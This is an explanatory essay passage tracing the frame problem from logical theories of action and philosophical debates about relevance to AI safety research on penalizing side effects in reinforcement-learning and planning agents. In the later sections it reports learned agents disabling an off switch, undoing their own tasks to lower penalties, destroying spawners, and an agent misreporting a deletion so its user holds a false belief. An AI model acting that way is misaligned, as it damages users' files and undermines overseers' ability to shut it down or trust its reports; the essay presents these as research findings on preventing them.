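A fluent is true if an earlier event made it true and nothing has ended it since. By default, a program assumes that only the known events occur and that they have only the stated effects. In Shanahan's version, circumscription minimizes events and their effects separately from the facts that hold at each time. This avoids the Yale shooting problem because no rule makes waiting end "loaded", so the program doesn't have to choose between the gun becoming unloaded and Fred dying.

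Suppose someone saved f in "data" at step 5. Deleting "test" at step 40 terminates in(f, data) if the link exists at that time. If a colleague clears "data" at step 55, that adds another event to the timeline. If the agent learns about this only later, it can add the event then and withdraw any conclusions that no longer follow. But until someone reports the colleague's action, the program treats it as not having happened.

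Delayed effects are events that other events trigger. Suppose that a system moves deleted files to a trash folder and erases them 30 steps later:

happens(trash(f), t) ∧ ¬clipped(t, in(f, trash), t + 30) → happens(erase(f), t + 30)

If the user takes the file out of the trash at step 60, in(f, trash) becomes false, and the erasure due at step 70 doesn't happen.

Indirect effects aren't always easy to distinguish from delayed ones. Thielscher suggests that a single step should cover everything that happens before someone can intervene. By this standard, the loss of f is an indirect effect of the deletion at step 40, but the overwriting of its last good copy at step 90 is a later event that the agent could still prevent.

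### Action languages and answer set programming

Action languages let people write such laws in a form close to English. Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues, in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, describe one called C+. In that style, the rules for lifting L1 could look like this:

- lift(L1) causes up(L1)
- caused open if up(L1) ∧ up(L2)
- inertial up(L2)

The last line is short for "caused up(L2) if up(L2) after up(L2)". If L2 was up before the action and is still up afterward, its having been up counts as a cause. Persistence is therefore a causal law too, and whoever writes the theory can leave it out for things that don't last, such as a login session that expires. Giunchiglia and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of these theories, a program can replace the causal laws with ordinary formulas. Each possible value of a fluent gets its own formula, under which the fluent has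 that value exactly when one of the causes listed for it applies. A program called the Causal Calculator uses such causal theories to plan and to predict effects.

Answer set programming is another way to run them. Its rule for persistence is essentially Reiter's old default:

holds(f, t + 1) if holds(f, t) and not ¬holds(f, t + 1)

Here "not" before a fact means that the program cannot derive that fact. An answer set contains exactly the facts that the rules support, much like a next state that passes McCain and Turner's test.

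The rules allow inference in only one direction, which also removes the difficulty with the Yale shooting. A program can derive Fred's death from a loaded gun and a shot, but not an unloaded gun from Fred's survival. The gun stays loaded by default, so Fred is dead in the only answer set. Lifschitz's 2015 article *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes how logic programming and fast solvers vindicated Reiter's default after years of suspicion.

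### In what sense the technical problem is solved

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", citing his own 1997 book and Lifschitz's 2015 article. Both men had spent years working on the solutions they were judging, but the record supports them. Shanahan writes that a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. The language in McCain and Turner's *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (1997) can express all of these except perhaps continuous change, for which Shanahan extended the event calculus. Neither system needs a list of everything that stays the same.

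The solution assumes that someone has supplied the fluents and all the causal laws. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard. A program can work out that the spoon has moved too only if it represents that the spoon is in the cup and has a law that contents move with their container. Thielscher acknowledges in a footnote that one cannot expect to derive an indirect effect if nothing in the formal description hints at it. Ginsberg and Smith likewise set aside obstacles that a system's language cannot describe.

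An agent that meets an unfamiliar system has to supply these things itself. Some are easy to find. A database's settings specify whether deleting a customer also deletes the orders, so the agent can translate those settings into causal laws and trace the consequences before it acts. Thielscher's lists of possible influences could also help an agent decide what to check. If it knows that links can carry a deletion into other folders, it has a reason to look for links in "test" first, even if it doesn't yet know how its command treats them. A language model can draw on general knowledge for many such laws, although models still make mistakes about indirect effects.

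Other laws may be undocumented. For example, an old script may watch the "data" folder and cancel a customer's order whenever a file disappears. An agent that doesn't know about the script has no fluent for the order and no law that connects it to the folder. If the agent also assumes that its list of effects is complete, which is the default in the event calculus, it will conclude that the deletion affected only files.

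An agent is more likely to miss a side effect that follows from a long causal chain. Suppose the agent knows nine out of ten of a system's causal laws, and a side effect depends on five of the system's laws in a row. If the missing laws are randomly distributed, the chance that the agent knows all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it lacks even one, it can't predict anything further along the chain, however well it reasons with the others.

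## The philosophers' objection about relevance, from 1978

An agent that knew every causal law of a system would still have to work out which ones are relevant to the command it is about to run. Philosophers have made this point since 1978, when Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them as it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". In 1983 Jerry Fodor similarly asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the epistemological frame problem.

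Suppose a robot has a million beliefs and moves a cup. Only a handful need to change. If the robot checks all million, it will find that handful, but slowly, and it has to start again after its next movement. If it checks only a few, it needs a way to choose them without first examining the rest. The sleeping dog strategy makes updating fast, but only because someone has already decided what to put in the description of the action.

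### The wagon and the bomb

Dennett explains the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it never works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. Their last robot, R2D1, can also label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes.

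R1 has all the facts it needs, but it is like an agent that knows "test" links to "data" and that its command follows links, yet never combines the two facts. R1D1 shows that deducing more implications does not solve the problem, because an action's implications never run out. R2D1 shows that sorting them also takes time. If R2D1 takes a tenth of a second to derive and label each of 10,000 implications, it needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, even if only one of them matters.

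Writing the labels into the logic doesn't help either. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding axioms never removes theorems. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Marvin Minsky observed that a program with axioms about relevance therefore still derives all the unwanted theorems, plus "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett concluded that an intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it all to decide what to ignore.

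Dennett disagreed with philosophers who thought this was only the old problem of induction, which asks what justifies our expectations about the future. Suppose R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything that might happen. It knows that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Although all these expectations are correct, R1D1 still has to find the last one before the bomb goes off. The example seems decisive, since even a perfect set of forecasts is useless to an agent that can't find the one it needs in time.

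Dennett also pointed out that people are not very good at this. Someone who has carefully planned how to move a piano upstairs often runs into a foreseeable obstacle. He suggested that people usually avoid painting themselves into corners by remembering stories about fools who did and by checking their progress often.

### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor argued that relevance has no fixed boundaries. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he contrasted thinking with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who knows they are the same length. Perception apparently cannot use that knowledge. Fodor called such a process encapsulated, meaning that it has access to only part of what a person knows.

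Thinking seems to have no such limit. In *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, Ludwig and Schneider (2008) give the example of a cold day that reminds someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because it was cold when they first heard it. Fodor compared ordinary thinking to science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere.

His argument can be set out roughly like this:

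1. To revise its beliefs rationally after an action, a thinker must use all the relevant evidence it has.
2. Any belief might be relevant to any action, and no rule fixes in advance which ones are.
3. A process that consults only a fixed portion of the beliefs will therefore sometimes miss relevant ones.
4. A process that examines every belief takes too long.
5. A computational process must do one or the other.
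6. So no computational process can revise beliefs rationally, in general, in the time available.

People apparently do revise their beliefs rationally, so Fodor concluded that the computational theory of mind cannot explain this part of thinking.

The fifth step is false as stated. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion, without reading them all. But as Shanahan, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, points out, someone first has to think of searching for bananas and mandolins. Similarly, an agent with a suitable index can find every link to "data" on a disk almost instantly, but only if it thinks to search for them.

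In 2000, Fodor published another argument, meant to show that the computational theory fails in principle. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. According to the theory, a mental process responds only to a thought's form, which is the same in both cases. Fodor inferred that form can't explain why the thought complicates only one of the plans.

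Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results depending on what it is added to. Adding a gram to the Moon hardly affects its size, but adding a gram to a star on the brink of collapse may affect it enormously. Fodor had accepted the same distinction in a simpler case. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but whether the total becomes odd or even depends on the text. This reply defeats the argument in principle. Ludwig and Schneider acknowledge that the relevance problem remains open, but regard it as an empirical puzzle about how a process finds the right beliefs in time, which further research might solve.

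### Fridgeons

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most facts persist when someone acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon, and turning it off changes them all back. Whether most facts persist therefore depends on which properties one counts.

Shanahan's reply is that fridgeons are easy to write down. In the notation of the situation calculus, one formula is enough:

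fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x, s) ∧ on(fridge, s)

A program can keep track of whether the fridge is on and work out which particles are fridgeons only if asked. Fridgeons therefore pose no difficulty for the logicians' version of the frame problem. Shanahan grants that Fodor was making a different point, about what justifies leaving "being a fridgeon" off the list of properties that normally persist.

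Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, give a practical reason to ignore fridgeons. If food is refrigerated, it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences. Nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, so the inference isn't worth the effort. This explains why people don't think about fridgeons, but it doesn't prove that most facts persist. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that an ordinary property, the location of an elementary particle, changes even more often, and people ignore that too. On this view, which seems right, the puzzle about fridgeons is another case of the relevance problem.

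Computers have many similar properties, such as "being on a disk with an even number of files". Saving one short note to a disk with a million files changes this property for every file already there. Nobody would call that a million side effects, so anyone who writes a program to count changes has to exclude such properties. Designers of penalties for side effects also have to choose which variables to count.

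### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

One possible way to decide what is relevant is to use the context. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed shelf matters more.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, argued that this only postpones the problem. A program has to recognize the context from certain features, and it needs a broader context to determine which features matter. It has to recognize that context too, which leads to what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts". In Gryz's example, two dots in a picture count as eyes only if one has already recognized a face. Similarly, whether losing a file from "data" matters depends on what the folder is for. The agent might find the folder's purpose in a note there, but it then has to judge whether the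 note is still current, which depends on the project's history.

Dennett thought the frame problem was a real discovery about intelligence, but Dreyfus, by Gryz's account, thought it was a pseudo-problem that came from the wrong model of the mind. In this view, people don't face the problem because they rely mostly on skills and bodily familiarity with the world instead of applying rules to stored facts. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, links Dreyfus's diagnosis to the philosopher Martin Heidegger and traces the mistake to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behavior.

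This may explain why adding more rules never seemed to be enough. It does not explain how familiarity picks out what is relevant, as Shanahan also notes. Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings. He thought they avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in context.

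### Whether philosophers changed the question

Many AI researchers replied that this had little to do with the frame problem. Patrick Hayes, who had helped to name it, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy proposed keeping the old name for the narrow problem and finding a new name for the wide one. He liked Drew McDermott's suggestion, the "prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that default reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. That was premature, since Hanks and McDermott presented the Yale shooting problem the following year.

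The complaint about the name is fair, and Dennett had already apologized for borrowing it. But it doesn't address the arguments about relevance, and McCarthy wrote that he agreed with almost all the rest of Dennett's paper. Dennett also argued for keeping the name, because if a solution to the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere, the name might belong to the part that is left. Something like this did happen with causal laws, which let a program derive indirect effects but still require someone to supply the right laws.

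Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, went further and argued that slight variations on familiar AI methods could easily solve the philosophers' problems, including John Haugeland's problem of how to keep track of important side effects efficiently. This was optimistic, because AI had until then succeeded mostly in narrow domains, where a designer could list everything that might be relevant.

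### Bounded rationality

A more substantial reply is that Fodor's first premise is false, because nobody uses all the relevant evidence they have. In Sperber and Wilson's example, someone decides to cook osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specializes in the dish. The cook doesn't think of the other evidence about her tastes gathered over years, including her remark that good veal is impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson regard this as reasonable, because thinking takes effort and a rational thinker tries to get the largest improvement in its beliefs for the least effort.

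Sperber and Wilson suggest that people start with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. Evolution and learning have made this a fairly good guide. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones. People put more effort into a line of thought while it is producing results and less when the results stop. Fodor had described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson answer that several lines of thought are always competing for attention, so people drop one when another looks more promising.

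This reply shows that Fodor's argument from holism is not a proof, because a thinker doesn't have to consider everything. It would also let R2D1 stop deliberating and act. It may stop Dreyfus's regress too, since a thinker whose attention goes to a sudden noise doesn't first have to identify the context. Fodor objected that the reply leaves open where to draw the boundary around what a thinker considers. Sperber and Wilson offer an answer, but it depends on the thinker already tending to notice roughly the right things.

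Those habits are least reliable for unusual side effects. Sperber and Wilson admit that their method would end some lines of thought "with great hidden potential" too early. Suppose that one folder in 1,000 contains a link to valuable files, and that losing them would mean losing 40 hours of work. Deleting a folder without checking then has an expected loss of 144,000 seconds / 1,000 = 144 seconds, while checking for links takes about one second. The check is worthwhile, but an agent can do this calculation only if it has considered that there might be a link.

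### Whether neural networks and language models escape

Fodor and Dreyfus were arguing about programs that store their beliefs as sentences. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so it has no list of sentences to search after each action. Some philosophers have argued that the problem also arises for neural networks; the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Haselager and van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for this view.

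Language models strengthen the case for escape. In the standard design, the model compares each word of its input with every earlier word. For a text of 100,000 words, that is about 5 billion pairs, which modern chips handle routinely. Within that text, the model can take everything into account and still finish in time, which Fodor's fourth step rules out. It also uses general knowledge without looking it up sentence by sentence. *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay published by Components, credits Dreyfus's 1972 attack on AI with helping to lay the philosophical foundations of this kind of learning.

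In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested whether models could pick out what is relevant. Thirteen models, counting variants, played a city guide whose user wanted to go to the library. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, including mimosa in bloom, free ice cream at a mall, an apartment building that might collapse, and train delays. The models had to decide which facts mattered for the route. They then learned that a path near the café was closed and that the user also wanted to take a train to a museum, which made the delays important. Oka ran the test five times per model and scored the answers out of 60. Several commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, consistently scored high, while the results for the smaller open models varied.

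The second part of the test is more interesting because the same fact becomes relevant when the goal changes. But Oka had already reduced a whole city to ten facts, few enough for R2D1 to handle. The test does not show whether a model would think of the train delays if nobody had mentioned them. Much stronger models have also appeared since, so a high score now would reveal little.

By contrast, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) maintains that AI still cannot tell important factors from unimportant ones on its own, and cites older literature, including Gryz. This is too strong as a general claim about current models, because the best models in Oka's study did make such distinctions, at least among facts they were given.

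A better objection is that a model may only be repeating patterns from its training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a wider dispute between those who credit language models with human-like abilities and those who see shallow pattern matching. Dennett had raised a similar worry about programs that relied on scripts, stored descriptions of typical situations such as a restaurant visit. These programs coped well while events followed the script, but in unusual cases they behaved like insects carrying out a fixed routine. The comparison is only partly fair to language models, because they learn their own patterns instead of relying on scripts that programmers wrote and had to repair by hand. They can also combine those patterns in new ways and can often change their plans when a command fails.

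Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Wheeler defines the frame problem as the difficulty of *explaining* how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant in its context. A model that responds well is evidence that ordinary computation can do much of what Fodor thought it couldn't. But if nobody can explain how the model does it, Wheeler's problem is still open. Without an explanation, it is also hard to predict which unusual cases the model will get wrong.

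An agent also faces the problem outside the text that the model can see. A disk with a million files is far too large to read before every command, so the agent has to choose which folders to list and which settings to look up. If it never lists the contents of "test", the link is not in the model's text, and comparing every word with every other word will not reveal it.

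## Penalties for side effects in trained and planning agents, from 2016

An agent that finds the link in "test" and works out what its command will do still needs a reason to spare the files in "data". A logic of action only predicts what will change, so it does not supply that reason. From 2016, AI safety researchers studied how to make an agent avoid changes that nobody asked for, without having to list them all.

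Most researchers who studied these penalties worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and no designer can anticipate every such side effect.

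Amodei and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the problem of side effects "seems related to the frame problem". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explained that listing everything an agent should not change is as impractical as listing everything an action does not change. Logicians can assume by default that things stay the same, but a designer can't assume that an agent will leave them alone. An agent that maximizes reward may break a vase to save a single step, so the designer has to give it a reason not to.

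The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use, the agent receives this at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(new state; baseline)

Here r is the task reward for action a in state s, d measures how far the new state is from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. The formula does not distinguish intended effects from unintended ones. An agent told to make an omelette will break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. Walking around a vase takes only a few extra steps, so a modest penalty is enough to protect it.

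### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This baseline gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes made by other people. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent may reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. On a shared disk, an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state would have a reason to delete whatever a colleague has saved since.

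The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after collecting its reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent whose task was to rescue a file from automatic erasure could likewise lower its penalty by returning the file to the trash.

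*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for moving a vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it does break, it would have broken whether or not the agent acted at that step. Comparing two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, fixes this. The penalty then depends on a model that predicts delayed effects, which is the kind of knowledge that causal laws were meant to supply.

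Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulation does not fully solve the problem. In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome under the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the original inaction baseline, the door stays shut and the vase intact, so closing the door is worthwhile. Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline, although the stepwise one had done better in their earlier experiments.

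Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, but closing the door prevents a side effect, while putting the vase back cancels the task. Neither baseline distinguishes between them. This matters in long runs, where an agent should repair its own accidents. If it empties "data" at step 40, a stepwise penalty gives it no reason to restore the files at step 50, and a version that counts every change would penalize it for doing so.

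Doing nothing can also be harmful. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a stepwise penalty would not discourage an agent at the wheel from spilling coffee in the car, because if the agent did nothing, the crash would spill it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that the agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

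One reply is to use a better default than doing nothing, such as having a car follow the road, but it is hard to define a default that suits every task. Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe, and that an agent does not cause the bad outcomes of doing nothing. This argument is reasonable for an agent that has not started its task, but not for one that is already driving. Likewise, an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable.

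### Three ways to measure a change

A designer also has to choose the measure d. An obvious choice is whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but this gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

A grid example shows how three better measures work. The top row has cells A, B and C, and the bottom row has D, E and F. The agent starts at A and must reach C, and a vase stands at B. Going through B takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going around through D, E and F takes four. The vase is intact in five of the 11 possible states, since the agent can then be anywhere except B, and broken in the other six.

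Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states and s′ is the baseline. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s, and 0 if it can't. From the start, the agent can reach all 11 states. After breaking the vase it can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has no penalty. If the agent loses 1 point of reward for each move and receives the breakage penalty once, it will take the detour when β is greater than 2 ÷ (5/11) = 4.4.

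The same formula works badly for files on a disk. Suppose each of n files is either present or permanently deleted. Deleting k of them leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If "test" holds 10 files, deleting them as the user asked already gives a penalty of 0.999, and losing every file in "data" as well adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more heavily and learning the weights from people. That might fix the problem, but someone would have to give feedback that distinguishes the two folders.

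Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In a later version, the reward is:

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. There are n such goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty. On the grid, take two auxiliary goals, standing at E with the vase intact and standing at F. Let each be worth 0.9ᵐ if the agent can get there in m steps:

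| First move from A | Steps to E, vase intact | Steps to F | Average change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Right, breaking the vase | never | 3 | 0.40 |
| Down | 2 | 3 | 0.08 |

Moving down incurs a small penalty because it brings the agent closer to both goals, and the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can keep its options open by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse.

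The third method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, rewards the agent for what it could still do after its task. In a world without chance, the extra reward at the end is:

β Σᵢ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose each possible future task on the grid is to reach one of the 11 states, with all 11 tasks equally likely and γ = 0.9. The reward for ending at C is then 0.81β if the vase is intact and 0.47β if it is broken.

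This reward alone would make the agent stop the customer from eating the sushi, since some future tasks might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the first task. The real agent earns credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. The customer eats the sushi when the second agent does nothing, so that agent can't complete any task that needs the sushi. The real agent therefore earns no credit for saving it.

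### Results on small grids

These methods first faced tests in gridworlds, which are boards of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes on each board, and averaged the results over 20 runs. On the third board, a box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good. In these results for a version of relative reachability that discounts distant states, 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the unwanted one:

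| Board | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

On the first two boards, the agent did well without a penalty, and adding one with the wrong baseline ruined its behavior. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β that gave the best score on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Designers of real systems have no such measure for effects they haven't thought of.

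Turner and colleagues tested their agent on five boards, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five, but a version that learned without a model disabled an off switch. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two, disabling the switch and putting a rescued vase back on the belt. On the box board, five random goals were enough for Turner and colleagues' agent to keep the box out of the corner. The researchers took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others, so a designer doesn't have to guess the right goals.

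For the 2020 tests, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which boxes block an agent collecting coins. Taking a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for reversibility had no reason to avoid further irreversible actions after taking one, and it pushed the boxes against the walls. It caused two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three. The exact future-task method caused none with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. An approximation using a neural network averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

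### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a larger and less predictable world. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are so fragile that one careless step can set off changes far away. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been without the agent, so a perfect score is 0.

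An agent without a penalty learned its tasks but damaged the green patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized every cell that differed from its starting value. This helped somewhat on still boards, although a large penalty made the agent stop doing its tasks. On boards with spawners, which create new cells at random, the agent tended to destroy the spawners, as in the sushi problem but on a much more complex board.

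Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The comparison is with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

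| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

These were good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but they also weaken the case for arbitrary auxiliary goals. With a random formula in place of the trained network, the method reduced side effects only slightly on three of the four tasks, and adding more goals did not help as it had on the small grids. The tests also used the same boards on which the agents had trained. When every episode used a new board, side effects increased but stayed below those of the agent with no penalty.

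### Planning around other people's goals

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues returned to the logic of action. They used STRIPS, the 1971 method that lists only what each action changes, and defined a fluent side effect as any fluent (a fact that actions can change) that a plan changes when that change is not part of the goal. A planner can then look for the plan with the fewest such changes.

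The method adds bookkeeping steps so that an ordinary planner can minimize side effects. After reaching its goal, the planner has to tick off every fluent outside the goal. Ticking off a changed fluent adds a penalty of 1, and an unchanged one adds nothing, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that changes the fewest fluents outside the goal.

Counting changes was a poor guide to harm. In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross oiled squares. The truck can clean up to three squares. The ordinary plan changed 17 fluents and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals, such as a beaver reaching a tree. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 fluents but still blocked all three goals.

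Klassen and colleagues therefore also defined goal side effects, which make another agent's goal impossible, and policy side effects, which make another agent's existing way of reaching its goal fail. To count goal side effects, the planner copies the final state, tries each of the other agents' goals from there, and takes a penalty for those it can't reach. The resulting plan blocked only one of the animals' goals, but took 38 seconds to find instead of half a second.

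This also addresses a weakness of the earlier penalties, which protect the acting agent's own options. A tall robot could put a tool on a high shelf that it can reach but a shorter person can't. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about attainable utility preservation and future tasks. But Klassen and colleagues' method requires a list of what other agents might want. It also assumes that they act only after the first agent has finished, whereas people keep using a disk while an agent works on it.

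The planner can count only changes that its action descriptions include. Suppose an agent can delete "test" directly or remove the link first. If the description of deletion covers files behind links, removing the link first has fewer side effects, so the planner prefers it. With the simpler STRIPS operator for deletion, both plans appear to leave "data" alone, and the penalty makes no difference. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a representation too simple to record whether a vase is broken.

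### Leaving someone with a false belief

Some side effects change what people know. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) give the example of someone who eats the last of a chocolate cake while another person still expects to have it after dinner. Eating the cake makes the other person's belief false without changing it. An agent that empties "data" and reports only that it deleted "test" likewise makes its user's belief about "data" false.

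An agent can also cause ignorance by moving things to places people don't know about. Even a true belief can do harm, as when someone learns of their own surprise party.

Their remedy extends Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, who rewarded an agent partly for how well others could do after it. Leaving out discounting, the robot's extra reward at the end of its task is:

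α · E[V(h, s)]

V(h, s) is the reward a person can expect when starting from state s after observing history h, E is the average over what that person might want, and α is a weight. Including h matters because a person who didn't see the robot move the plates will look for them in the old place.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where the human can't see inside closed cupboards. A robot with no such reward put dishes and utensils in whichever cupboard was nearer, and a person looking for dishes lost 7 points. A person who would check only one cupboard never found the dishes. In another test, the robot knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. A robot that assumed people could see everything also knocked over the sign. With the full method, the robot lost 4 points by returning each item to its place and 2 points by walking around the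 sign, and the person lost nothing.

The experimenters wrote the human's possible behaviors by hand, so the robot did not have to discover what people believe. The method also discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected reward. If a user never opens "data" again, a false belief about it does not lower their expected reward, so the method does not discourage it.

### Learning which effects people mind

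None of these calculations shows whether a user cares about a particular change. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that a robot may see that it has scratched a wall but not know that anyone objects. They attribute many side effects to incomplete models, and give the qualification and ramification problems as two reasons why designers can't complete those models.

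In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the agent learns a penalty for side effects after deployment. It collects feedback, such as a person's approval or correction of its actions, generalizes from it to predict which actions people will mind, and plans again. The task takes priority, but the user sets a slack δ, the amount of task performance the agent may give up. If the best plan has value V*, the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted penalty among those with value at least V* − δ.

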